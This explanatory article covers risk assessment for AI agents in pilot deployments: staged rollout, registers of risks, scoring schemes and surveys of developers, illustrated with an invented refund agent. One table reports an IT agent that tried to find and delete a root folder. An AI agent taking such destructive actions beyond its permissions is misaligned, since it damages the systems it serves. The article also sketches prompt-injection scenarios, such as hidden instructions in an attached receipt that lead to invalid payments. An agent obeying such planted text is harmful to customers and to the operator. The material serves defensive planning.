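# Risk assessment for autonomous AI agents during pilot deployment

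## What a pilot of an AI agent is, and what it has to decide

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, today usually a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change things in the world. It might edit files, update a customer database or make a payment. Organisations often start with a pilot deployment, in which the agent does real work with limits on users, tasks, permissions or time, to learn whether wider use is acceptable. The organisation has to assess the risk of what the agent could do wrong during the pilot and, afterwards, whether the results justify full rollout. Full rollout means releasing the agent to all intended users and for all intended tasks, with the permissions and level of human review planned for normal use.

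In an invented example, an online retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's request, checks the order against the company's records and refund policy, and pays out. If it cannot settle a case, it hands the case to a member of staff, a step known as escalation. The pilot covers 600 cases, and full rollout would cover 20,000 a month.

### How an agent's risks differ from a chatbot's

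A chatbot can give a customer false information about refunds, but an agent with a payment tool can also send the money. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), attributes what an agent can do to its action-space and its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow, and autonomy is the degree to which it chooses its own steps. An agent that can look up orders but has no payment tool cannot overpay anyone, however much autonomy it has. It also matters whether someone can undo the action. Staff can move a meeting that an agent booked for the wrong day, but they may be unable to recover money it sent to the wrong account.

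Errors also build on each other. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) puts the agent's trajectory at the centre of testing for this reason. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations in one run, and on software tasks it often exceeds 40 steps. A wrong decision at step 7 may only become visible at step 50. If each of 40 steps had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about two runs in three would contain no mistakes. Real steps are not independent, and agents sometimes recover, so this is only an illustration. Suppose the refund agent matches a request to the wrong order at its second step. Everything it does afterwards may be correct for that wrong order, and the closing message to the customer will look fine, so someone has to read the trajectory to find the fault.

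An agent's behavior can also vary between runs, because language models generate their output partly by random sampling. The same request can lead to a payment in one run and a refusal in the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of outcome from consistency of trajectory and of cost, since an agent that reaches the same answer by a different route each time is still hard to audit. One successful run does not show that an agent will complete a task reliably. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), repeated runs on 87 tasks produced at least one success on 24 of them, but only 12 of those 24 succeeded every time.

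Finally, an agent reads text written by strangers, some of whom want to misuse it. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in an email, a document or a web page, and the agent carries them out as if they came from its owner. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical scenario similar to the refund case. An organisation lets an agent sort customer support tickets and connects it to an outside scheduling component without checking that component's access rights. An attacker takes over the component and uses it to reach the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, which could happen even if the refund agent itself were well made.

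### What "risk" means here

A risk consists of a scenario, the likelihood that it happens, and the consequence if it does. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, using "failure mode" for the mechanism by which a system can fail and "risk" for that mechanism together with its probability and severity. The distinction is useful for pilots because one bad case is enough to reveal a scenario nobody had thought of, while estimating its likelihood takes many.

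IMDA names five types of harm that agents can cause. The retailer can find a scenario for each:

1. Erroneous action: the payment system times out, the agent tries again, and the customer gets the refund twice.
2. Unauthorised action: a customer hides an instruction in an attached receipt, and the agent pays a claim that company policy rules out.
3. Unfair treatment: the agent turns down valid claims more often when the customer writes in clumsy English.
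4. Data breach: the agent's reply to one customer contains another customer's address.
5. Disruption of connected systems: the agent gets stuck in a loop and floods the payment system with calls until nobody can get a refund.

These would become the first entries in the retailer's risk register, a list of possible harms with the likelihood, impact, controls and owner of each.

### From simulation to full rollout

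In a report for the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid and colleagues propose four stages of testing: simulations, sandboxed tests with realistic constraints, a pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. They focus on systems in which several agents work together under one organisation's control, but treat the single agent as the baseline because groups of agents can fail in the same ways. Exposure to harm rises with each stage, so that failures appear early, while the organisation can still contain and reverse them. Each stage also checks the assumptions of the one before. If the pilot results contradict the sandbox results, the team should find out why before continuing. The argument for this approach rests on prudence rather than measured results, but it is hard to dispute.

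Engineers usually divide the sequence into more stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on controllers that learn by trial and error, lists, in order, offline tests, simulation, replay, shadow mode, a canary release and full deployment. Language-model agents need one more stage, in which a person approves each action. That stage would be unworkable for some of the controllers the textbook covers, such as those for communication networks, which can make decisions too fast for a person to follow.

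In **simulation**, the agent works on invented cases with imitation tools, so no customer can be harmed. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents this way. Batches of 100 trajectories took under ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls and a server set-up that lacked the component for reading tool calls. But any tool that would have changed something returned a made-up response, so the simulation did not test side effects, delays or the behaviour of the bank's other systems. The same kind of simulation would leave the refund agent's payments untested.

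Reid and colleagues suggest a crude correction for this gap, which is to multiply the failure rate *p* from the simulation by a safety factor *n*, giving an expected rate in deployment of about *p* × *n*. With a factor of 3, a failure rate of 1% becomes 3%. The factor should be larger where the real setting is complex, and choosing it is a matter of judgement. The correction doesn't help with failures that never occurred in simulation, because their measured rate is zero and stays zero when multiplied. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend deliberate attacks and induced faults over more runs under normal conditions.

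In a **replay of past cases**, the retailer runs the agent on closed refund requests and compares its decisions with what staff did at the time. The agent still can't cause a wrong payment, but it now handles customers' personal data. Replay adds evidence of how the agent handles real messages, such as emails that lack an order number or contain two complaints. It can't show how a case would continue if the agent asked a question that the clerk never asked, because the file contains no answer.

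In **shadow mode**, the agent works on real cases alongside the existing process, and the organisation records its proposed actions without carrying them out. The pilot starts at this stage because the work is live, even though the agent cannot yet make payments. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, treats shadow mode as the most important discipline in a first 90-day project because it reveals missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. For instance, a clerk may know that the warehouse always logs returns a day late and allow for it, but the agent cannot do the same unless somebody writes it down.

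In shadow mode, the retailer would simply compare the agent's proposed refund with the clerk's. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) uses this approach for updates to AI components in robots and similar systems, comparing the old and new versions' outputs on the same live input. When the agent and the clerk disagree, someone has to check who was right, because the agent may not be the one in error. Shadow mode also cannot show what a customer does after an unexpected refusal from the agent, since the customer hears only from the clerk.

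In the **supervised phase**, a person approves or checks each action before it takes effect. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating agents in large companies, places this at Level 2 on a scale from 0, an agent confined to a sandbox, to 4, an agent that executes whole workflows under continuous monitoring. *CAGE-1* recommends that most companies start at Level 1 or 2. Customers are exposed to any mistakes the reviewer misses, but the retailer learns whether approved payments arrive, how customers respond, and how often staff overrule the agent.

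Reid and colleagues warn in a footnote that a pilot may involve closer human oversight than the organisation plans for full deployment, and that this oversight can mask problems which appear once people step back. They were writing about coordination between agents, but the point also holds for one agent working alone. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of $500 where $50 is due, and the clerk corrects it before approving. The customer gets $50 and the retailer records no harm. After full rollout, with no clerk checking, the customer gets $500. The retailer therefore has to keep the agent's original proposal as well as the final action, or its count of harms will measure the combined work of the agent and the clerk rather than the agent's alone.

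In a **canary release**, the organisation sends a small share of the traffic or users to the agent and compares them with the rest before raising the share. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) puts the starting share for a new version at 1–5% and monitors customer satisfaction, escalations and errors. If the agent now acts without prior approval, the customers in that share bear the full risk, and the retailer sees for the first time what the agent does on its own. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, adds automatic rollback, triggered by events such as a data-leak alert or an abnormal pattern of tool calls.

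*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets two conditions that seem worth adopting for any pilot. Someone must have explicit authority to stop the canary under a condition fixed in advance, and the agent must not change during the canary, because the organisation would then no longer be watching the agent it tested. If a retailer's supplier swaps the underlying model halfway through, the retailer has in effect run two smaller pilots. The paper also suggests that shadow mode or human approval may suit agents that modify records or trigger other processes better than a live canary. Following that suggestion would keep the refund agent in its supervised phase for longer.

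As well as limiting an agent's share of traffic, an organisation can start with experienced users, safer tools or less critical systems, as IMDA suggests. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. It allowed only its own employees to use them, only on low-risk systems, and without connections to outside tool servers.

**Full rollout** exposes everyone to the agent. The added volume and time bring rare events, heavy load and slow changes in what customers ask for. Reid and colleagues include monitoring in this stage because some failures will have gone undetected in all the earlier stages.

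### What a pilot is not

People use "pilot" loosely for several other exercises, including demonstrations. A demonstration shows that an agent can do a task at least once, on a case the presenter chose. Agents vary so much between runs that this success is weak evidence about the next case.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, and it can be far larger than any pilot. In *MetaRoute-Bench*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of deciding an agent's next operation over 43,200 simulated runs. The best reached 79.4% success, compared with 76.7% for a strong fixed rule. Because a simulator produced every result, they state that this is not evidence of production effectiveness, and more simulated runs would not have changed that.

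A test of business value measures whether the agent saves time or money. On the same 600 cases, an agent that halves handling time but occasionally sends a customer's address to a stranger could pass this test and fail a risk assessment. Some uses may be too risky to pilot at all. *The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment among the things companies should avoid, which would rule out the refund agent in its final form, though perhaps not a version that prepares payments for a clerk.

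In the US government, calling a system a pilot has legal consequences. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, gives pilots their own status, separate from deployed systems, in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). OMB's memorandum M-25-21 exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, which include testing before deployment and an impact assessment. To qualify, a pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must certify it. People must be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The limit on duration matters because a pilot that never ended would be an ordinary deployment with fewer checks.

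### Four possible outcomes

At the end of a stage the organisation makes a go/no-go decision. Despite the name it has four possible outcomes:

- Expand: give the agent more users, tasks or permissions, or less review.
- Extend: keep the same limits and collect more cases, because the evidence is too thin to decide.
- Narrow: take some tasks or permissions away. The retailer might let the agent pay refunds under $50 and send the rest to staff.
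- Stop: end the deployment.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide describes continuous evaluation to determine when to widen an agent's scope and when to withdraw autonomy and access after failures. *Governed Capability Evolution* has three levels of withdrawal: immediate removal, a return to the sandbox or shadow mode, and restriction to lower-risk settings. Each time, the organisation is judging the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the planned controls are in place. It should fix its acceptance criteria before the first case comes in.

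Stopping a pilot also takes preparation. When a software update fails its canary release, engineers restore the previous version. The refund agent does work that clerks used to do, so the retailer can go back to the old process only if it has kept those clerks on.

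## How assessors identify and score the risks of an agent

The retailer's risk register lists five scenarios but has no numbers yet. Before the pilot starts, someone has to judge how serious each scenario is, choose controls and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Published schemes differ in detail, but the work usually has six steps.

1. Describe the agent's tools, data and permissions. The description should include limits, because a tool that can pay at most $50 carries much less risk than one with no ceiling.
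2. List harm scenarios. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through the system. A customer's attached receipt is untrusted, and the agent reads it just before deciding whether to pay.
3. Score likelihood and impact. IMDA links impact to the sensitivity of the data, the agent's power to change records and the chance of undoing its actions. Autonomy and complex tasks raise likelihood. Access to outside systems raises both.
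4. Choose controls. A payment ceiling reduces impact, and a filter for hidden instructions reduces likelihood.
5. Judge the residual risk, asking what could still go wrong with the controls working as planned, and what could go wrong if they fail.
6. Name an owner for each risk, who has the authority to change the agent or suspend it.

Two published schemes for assessing an agent's risks share the abbreviation ARC but have little else in common. GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability framework produces a list of risks to control, while the Responsible AI Institute's TrustX Agent Risk Classification puts the whole agent into one risk tier.

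### GovTech's register of risks

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the GovTech framework, which analyses an agent by its capabilities, meaning the actions it can carry out on its own. It uses capabilities because a list of tools would be too detailed and soon go out of date. Several search tools do the same job, while a single connection to a code-hosting service may let an agent both read and change code. The framework has thirteen capabilities, including business transactions, official communication and code execution. Risks can also come from an agent's components (its model, tools, instructions and memory) and from the design of the system, such as its access controls and monitoring.

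The assessor writes each risk by combining one of these elements with a failure mode and a hazard. The framework has three failure modes: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The hazards are nine kinds of damage, from data breaches to the spread of false information. For the refund agent, "business transactions", "external manipulation" and "fraud" combine into the risk that a hidden instruction makes the agent pay an invalid claim.

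Some combinations make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the register manageable but favours failures that someone has already published. A retailer with an unusual payment system would have to add the risks specific to that system.

The draft register contains 46 risks, each with recommended controls at three levels. Organisations must adopt the controls at Level 0 and should adopt or adapt those at Level 1. Level 2 controls are for high-risk systems. One control for business transactions would suit the retailer well. It allows the agent only to propose a payment, which a separate program then executes.

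The assessor then scores each risk for impact, from 1 (minimal) to 5 (catastrophic), and for likelihood, from 1 (very rare) to 5 (very likely). The organisation sets a threshold on each scale. A risk that reaches both thresholds counts as relevant and needs controls.

Khoo and colleagues demonstrate the method on Researcher, a hypothetical agent that searches the web and writes reports. Its owner sets the minimum scores at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through a malicious website scores 4 for impact, because a manipulated agent could cause harm well beyond the system, and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have already done this without needing access to the system. The use of a compromised model scores 3 for impact but only 1 for likelihood, because the company gets its models from trusted suppliers. That risk is excluded because its likelihood is below the minimum.

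The paper's totals for Researcher are less dependable than its reasoning. The main text lists 10 of 38 risks as relevant, leading to 17 controls, whereas the appendix scores 28 entries and marks 9 as relevant. Only three risk numbers appear in both lists of relevant risks. Two of the ten in the main text, 53 and 54, don't exist in the register, which has 46 entries, so the register may have been renumbered without the example being updated. The appendix also scores one risk twice, the inability to audit failures when records are missing, with an impact of 1 and then 2. The difference doesn't change the outcome here, but it could near a threshold.

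GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, a guide to using the framework, only briefly covers the last step, assessing residual risk. It has no standard template for this step because the answer depends heavily on how the agent is used. It advises teams to ask where harm could still occur despite the controls, and how those controls are limited. This is reasonable advice, but it gives teams less structure for the most consequential decision than for any other.

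The guide's example is a fact-checking agent that GovTech staff built. They scored 35 risks and kept six. Even with controls, they expected the agent to have trouble telling authoritative sources from unreliable ones in specialised subjects. To manage this residual risk, they planned small pilots in specific domains, with experts checking the answers, before any wider use.

The guide also uses a different rule from the paper. It multiplies impact by likelihood and keeps risks that score above 9. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 scores 10, so the guide's rule keeps it, but the thresholds for Researcher exclude it because its likelihood is below 4. The retailer should choose its rule before scoring anything, or it will be tempted to pick whichever gives the shorter list.

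### TrustX's three tiers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) classifies the agent as a whole. The assessor first records which of seven types the agent is, such as knowledge assistant or transaction agent. The assessor also uses a checklist of six properties, including whether the system has a goal and can affect its environment, to establish whether it is an agent. The checklist does not affect the agent's risk tier.

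Assessors next assign the agent one of five autonomy levels, each named after the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who directs every action. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who plans and acts with the agent. At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives advice while the agent leads. At level 4, the user is an approver who steps in only for specified risky actions. At level 5, the user is an observer who can only watch.

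The core of the scheme is a set of twelve dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3. The last two columns of the table show the refund agent's scores in shadow mode and at full rollout, assuming that it keeps memory within a conversation but not between conversations.

| Dimension | A score of 1 means | A score of 3 means | Shadow mode | Full rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 1 | 2 |
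| Decision scope | Decisions within one task | Enterprise-wide decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 1 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full power to execute transactions | 1 | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Cross-domain or third-party systems | 2 | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | 1 | 3 |
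| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | No combining of data | Combines or infers across sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Multiple tools or external paths | 1 | 2 |

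An agent is in Tier 3 (high risk) if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy is at level 5. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and in Tier 1 if every score is 1. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 can also move a borderline agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2. The refund agent would be in Tier 2 in shadow mode and Tier 3 at full rollout. Tier 1 calls for documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch, and Tier 3 adds outside validation and possibly board approval.

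Liu and colleagues include the average to separate low from medium risk, but under these rules it has no effect. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, and that score already rules out Tier 1. The highest score therefore determines the tier almost entirely. They defend this by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. In one of their examples, a decision support system averages 1.42 but still falls in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data.

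This caution means the tiers separate agents poorly. Of the seven example profiles, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. A single disputed score can also decide the result. In the table, customers' addresses count as confidential data, which scores 2. If the retailer's lawyers consider them regulated data instead, the agent is in Tier 3 even in shadow mode, when it cannot pay anyone.

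One of the paper's profiles, the transaction agent, is directly relevant to the refund agent because it covers agents that execute purchases and payments. It scores 1 for action authority and ends up in Tier 2. By the wording of the rubric, full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which would put it in Tier 3. A retailer should therefore score its own agent rather than copy the profile.

TrustX is also of limited use for learning from a pilot, because its calculation doesn't include a failure rate. The agent's tier would be the same whether it handled all 600 refunds correctly or got 60 of them wrong. The retailer can use the tier to decide how much scrutiny to apply before the pilot. In GovTech's framework, the pilot's results could at least change the likelihood scores.

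### Scoring one action at a time

A refund agent's actions differ widely in risk: looking up an order is nearly harmless, while sending $500 to a new bank account is not. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, therefore score individual actions, either before deployment or while the agent is running. A language model or a person gives an action a score between 0 and 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility. If an action has several relevant contexts, AURA first takes a weighted average across them within each dimension. The overall score, gamma, is then

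gamma = 100 × (sum of each dimension's weight × its score) ÷ (sum of the weights).

In the sample settings, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 gets extra safeguards, and one above 60 goes to a person. For example, suppose a web agent is about to submit someone's personal details to an untrusted site. The action scores 58, so the agent pauses to confirm the email address and verify the user.

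Suppose the $500 refund scores 0.9 for irreversibility, 0.2 for consent and 0.1 for privacy, with equal weights. Gamma is then 40, in the middle band, although the payment is nearly impossible to undo. TrustX avoids this averaging problem by using the highest score. Satta Chiris and Mishra address it by also measuring how unevenly the risk is spread. Their concentration coefficient, 200 times the standard deviation of the scores, is about 71 out of 100 here, a sign that someone should look at the individual dimensions. But the sample bands use gamma alone, so the retailer would need an extra rule to send such a payment to a clerk.

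### The trouble with multiplying scores

The retailer's scores for three risks of the refund agent show a different problem with grids that multiply likelihood by impact. The frequencies and costs in the table are invented, based on an assumed 20,000 cases a month.

| Scenario | Impact | Likelihood | Product | Assumed frequency and cost | Expected cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for an order number that the customer already gave | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 case in 10, $1 of staff time | $2,000 |
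| A payment times out and the customer gets the refund twice | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 case in 200, $50 | $5,000 |
| An attacker takes over the payment tool and empties the refund account | 5 | 1 | 5 | Once in 10 years, $2 million | About $16,700 |

The attack scores the same as the needless question and lower than the double refund, yet its expected cost is about eight times that of the question and more than three times that of the double refund. Even this comparison understates the difference, because the retailer can absorb a loss of $5,000 a month, but losing $2 million in one night might bankrupt it.

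Multiplying the scores gives misleading results because they are only ranks. An impact of 5 is worse than an impact of 1, but the scale does not specify how much worse. Multiplication treats it as five times worse, when in this example it is two million times worse. Likelihood scores understate differences in the same way.

An assessor who applied either of GovTech's rules mechanically would drop the attack, the worst scenario on the register, before considering controls. Its likelihood of 1 is below the minimum of 4 used for Researcher, and its product of likelihood and impact is 5, below the guide's cut-off of 9. Assessors can easily fix this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5 on the list, however unlikely it seems. Defining each score in advance also helps, for instance by stating that an impact of 5 means a loss of more than $1 million.

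There is still a decent case for using a grid. Before a pilot, the retailer has no data on how often attackers take over its payment tool, so an estimate of "once in 10 years" is as much a guess as a likelihood score of 1, and looks more precise than it is. People from different departments can fill in a grid in an afternoon. If the payments engineer gives the attack a 1 and the fraud analyst gives it a 3, they have to explain their scores, and may discover that the refund account has no daily limit, which is more useful than agreeing on a 2.

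This justifies using the grid to start a discussion, but not adding up the products to compare two agents or approving a pilot because every product is below some threshold.

### Before and during a gradual release

Once the retailer has chosen its controls, it has to find out whether they work. In version 1.0 of its voluntary framework, from January 2026, IMDA asks organisations to test four things before release:

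- whether the agent completes the task accurately
- whether it follows policy and asks for approval when it should
- whether it calls the right tools, with the right inputs and permissions, in the right order
- how it responds to errors and unusual cases

Organisations should test the agent's whole trajectory and repeat the tests on varied data to catch rare behaviour. IMDA wants the test environment to resemble the real one as closely as possible, but warns against giving the agent access too early to tools that affect the real world. To test the double refund, the retailer could build a copy of its payment system that produces realistic time-outs and error messages but moves no money.

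As the organisation gradually widens the release, IMDA asks it to monitor the agent continuously and decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one might halt the agent until a person has examined it. People should approve irreversible or high-stakes actions, including payments, as well as unusual behaviour.

Approval only helps if the reviewers pay attention. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. It asks organisations to audit human oversight regularly. Version 1.5, from May 2026, also suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. If a clerk approves 200 refunds in an hour and overrides none, the agent may be excellent or the clerk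 may no longer be reading the requests.

The update also treats third-party agents and system complexity as factors that make harm more likely. It recommends a process for managing changes so that a small modification doesn't cause a larger failure elsewhere. For a pilot, that means reassessing the agent when its instructions or tools change. Version 1.0 doesn't specify a failure rate at which to pause or widen a release, so the retailer has to set its own.

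Article 60 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires official approval for some real-world tests of AI systems. It covers tests conducted outside a regulatory sandbox on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring. The provider must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and have it approved. A test may last up to six months, with a possible extension of another six. Participants generally have to give informed consent and may withdraw at any time, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside Annex III, but the retailer should still make sure it can reverse the agent's decisions, since it would then have to work out how to recover a wrong payment before making one.

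### Evidence that the schemes work

There is very little evidence that any of these schemes reduces harm. Khoo and colleagues state that their framework has not yet been evaluated empirically. Both agents in their paper are hypothetical, although the paper cites a real example or an academic study for each entry in the register. GovTech's fact checker is a real system, but the guide uses an assumed cut-off for the example and does not compare the scores with what happened in use.

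Liu and colleagues describe their seven profiles as illustrative and acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently. Satta Chiris and Mishra offer one sample case and give no measurements to support the benefits they list. These examples show that someone can follow the procedures from start to finish. To show that the scores predict failures, researchers would have to assess a number of agents, run them, and compare the scores with the failures that occurred.

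The Australian government came closer to a real test, though its tool was for AI uses in general rather than for agents. From September to November 2024, 21 agencies tested a draft impact assessment on their own projects. Officials first rated each project's risks. If every rating was low, they could stop after three sections and ask an executive to endorse the project. Otherwise they had to complete eight more sections, including a legal review.

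The results were moderately encouraging. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* reports that close to two-thirds of survey responses credited the tool with identifying risks that existing processes would have missed (15 of 23, according to its *Context, data and rationale*). Some of these responses came from large agencies with extensive risk procedures of their own. About four in ten responses reported that the assessment had led to changes in the project, which is arguably better evidence because a change is more concrete than an impression that the form was useful. But the respondents were volunteers reporting on their own work, and the pilot did not examine whether the extra risks were real or important.

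The pilot also tested the tool on few difficult cases. Of 43 reported assessments, 22 were of low-risk uses and ended after the first three sections, and only two uses were rated high-risk. Fourteen assessments went further, but none finished every section or completed the legal review. Most of the projects were still exploratory. The pilot therefore provides some support for using a checklist on simple projects, but almost none for using it on an agent that makes payments.

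Participants had particular trouble with scoring, and 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as a challenging section. Officials had to rate each risk after allowing for any controls, so a single number combined their estimates of the danger and of how well the controls worked. In its revision, the agency decided to focus on inherent risk, meaning the risk before controls. The retailer could record both inherent risk and residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls. If a payment ceiling reduces the impact score from 5 to 2, recording both scores shows how much depends on the ceiling.

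The agency also said that officials who knew little about AI may have rated some risky projects as low-risk, which could explain the small number of high-risk cases. Those projects would then have skipped the longer assessment that might have exposed the mistake. GovTech's thresholds have the same weakness, because the team never chooses controls for a risk that an assessor underrates at the start.

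## Which risks practitioners name, and which they rate alike

The retailer's register reflects the views of whoever filled it in. Before relying on it, the retailer may want to know which risks other teams worry about and whether a second assessor would have given the same scores. The claim that experts "consistently rate" a risk as serious can mean three different things. Suppose the retailer consults 30 employees about the refund agent.

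- Naming: 25 of the 30 mention double refunds when they describe what could go wrong.
- Ranking: 20 of the 30 put leaked addresses at the top of a list that everyone received.
- Scoring: two employees read the same 100 trajectories without consulting each other and give nearly all of them the same severity score.

Practitioners can name the same risk without agreeing on how serious it is. For example, all 30 employees could mention double refunds, while half consider them a nuisance and half a disaster. Only the scoring exercise measures inter-rater agreement, the extent to which people who assess the same thing independently give it the same rating. Most surveys of practitioners record only which risks they name.

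### The risks that developers raise

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had built agents for users and had already worked on reducing the agents' risks. The developers came from different product teams, and 20 worked on agents for customer support, IT or internal corporate services. Before the interview, each developer picked the three principles that most concerned them for their own product from a list of eight, which included privacy, accountability and fairness. The interviewer then asked about the team's latest discussion of a risk under each chosen principle. The answers covered ten risks.

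| Risk | Developers who raised it, out of 35 | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Model inaccuracy | 19 | Mistakes build up over several steps |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 | Clients in regulated fields want a record of every step |
| Leaks of confidential information | 14 | Company or customer data reaches the wrong user or tool |
| Attacks on connected resources, or damage to them | 10 | An IT agent tried to find and delete a root folder |
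| Violation of the agent's policy | 8 | Rules written into a prompt do not really constrain the agent |
| Unclear accountability | 8 | Several teams built parts of one system |
| Poor reproducibility | 8 | A more adaptable search agent gave less repeatable results |
| Compounding errors | 7 | Each extra agent is another point of failure |
| Compounding delays | 4 | Each tool or retrieval step adds waiting time |
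| Unauthorised use | 3 | In a test, an outsider could take over the agent and its host system |

The table would improve the retailer's register, which omits the second most common concern, actions that nobody can trace. An untraceable action does not hurt a customer by itself, but if the agent paid the wrong person, the retailer could not find out why without a record. The register does include unfair treatment of customers who write in clumsy English, which is unlike any of the ten concerns in the table.

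The interview format explains part of this gap. According to the list of participants, 24 of the 35 developers chose performance and testing as one of their three principles, and between 17 and 20 chose each of transparency, reliability, privacy and accountability. Only two chose fairness, and only three chose human, social and environmental wellbeing, which covers job losses. The interviewer's questions followed these choices, so they prompted most developers to talk about performance and hardly any to talk about unfairness. The choices are themselves evidence of priorities, but the developers didn't all answer the same questions, so 19 against zero overstates the difference.

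Lee and colleagues conclude that developers concentrate on risks close to the product and pay less attention to wider social harms such as job displacement and loss of privacy for end users. They contrast this with an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the public's main concerns about AI. Fourteen developers did raise leaks of confidential information, but they seem to have been thinking of their clients' interests more than end users'. One gave priority to leaks through outside tools because clients always worry about them. If the refund agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the developer may worry about an unhappy client, and the customer about her safety. Both would list the leak as a risk, but they might score its impact very differently.

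The developers also disagreed about who is at fault when an agent fails. One called the agent "just a tool" and thought the office worker using it would be to blame if it did not work well. Another did not want an employee to lose their job over the agent's mistake. Both count as developers who discussed accountability, so a count of mentions is weak evidence of agreement.

All 35 participants worked for one company, and Lee and colleagues recruited people with experience of addressing risks, who are probably more alert to them than most developers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on a wider sample, with interviews of 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use, and six of the interviewed teams were running pilots.

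Practitioners were asked about obstacles to deployment rather than possible harms, and reliability was the biggest obstacle. Three problems recurred in the interviews. Seven teams lacked tests that covered the agent's real work and had to build them from scratch while experts reviewed its output. Five found that the agent's work became less correct as tasks became more complex, especially when it had to combine different kinds of data. Five teams, some of which also reported the other problems, had trouble connecting the agent to older systems with their own security and compliance requirements.

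The interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, although 69% of the surveyed systems retrieve confidential data. Many teams relied on system design for protection, for example by giving the agent read-only access to data. Read-only access would not work for a refund agent, which has to send money.

Both studies therefore suggest that developers think first about whether the agent gets its work right. Their agreement strengthens this finding somewhat, because the two groups of researchers asked different questions of different people. But a fraud team, a union representative or a customer might think first about other risks, and neither study interviewed them as such. Pan and colleagues also collected their answers in 2025, and models have improved so much since then that reliability may no longer rank as far ahead of other concerns.

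### The risks they put first

Lee and colleagues also had each developer rank five risks, drawn at random from those the developer had marked as relevant. Two developers could therefore receive lists with no risks in common, and even when their lists shared a risk, they were ranking it for different products. For these reasons, the rankings cannot show how far the 35 developers agree.

The paper lists five risks for each developer, apparently in ranked order, since the order matches the priorities that developers explain in their interviews. Sixteen lists included a leak of confidential information, either to a user or to a tool, and 13 of those put a leak first. If the order were random, a leak would have come first on about five. Twelve lists included redundant actions, where an agent repeats steps that do not help. Three developers put these first and five put them last.

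A leak is bad for almost any product, while a repeated step may be trivial in one and make another unusable. But all 16 developers who had a leak on their lists had already chosen privacy and security as one of their three main concerns, so they were likely to rank a leak highly. A fair test would give every developer the same list.

The same lists weaken the case that developers rank social harms low. Job losses appeared on only one list, in fourth place. Another developer put the agent's effect on human agency (people's ability to think and choose for themselves) above four other risks. Most developers had no social harm to rank because they had not chosen the principle it belonged to. They showed little interest in the subject, but they never judged job losses to matter less than data leaks.

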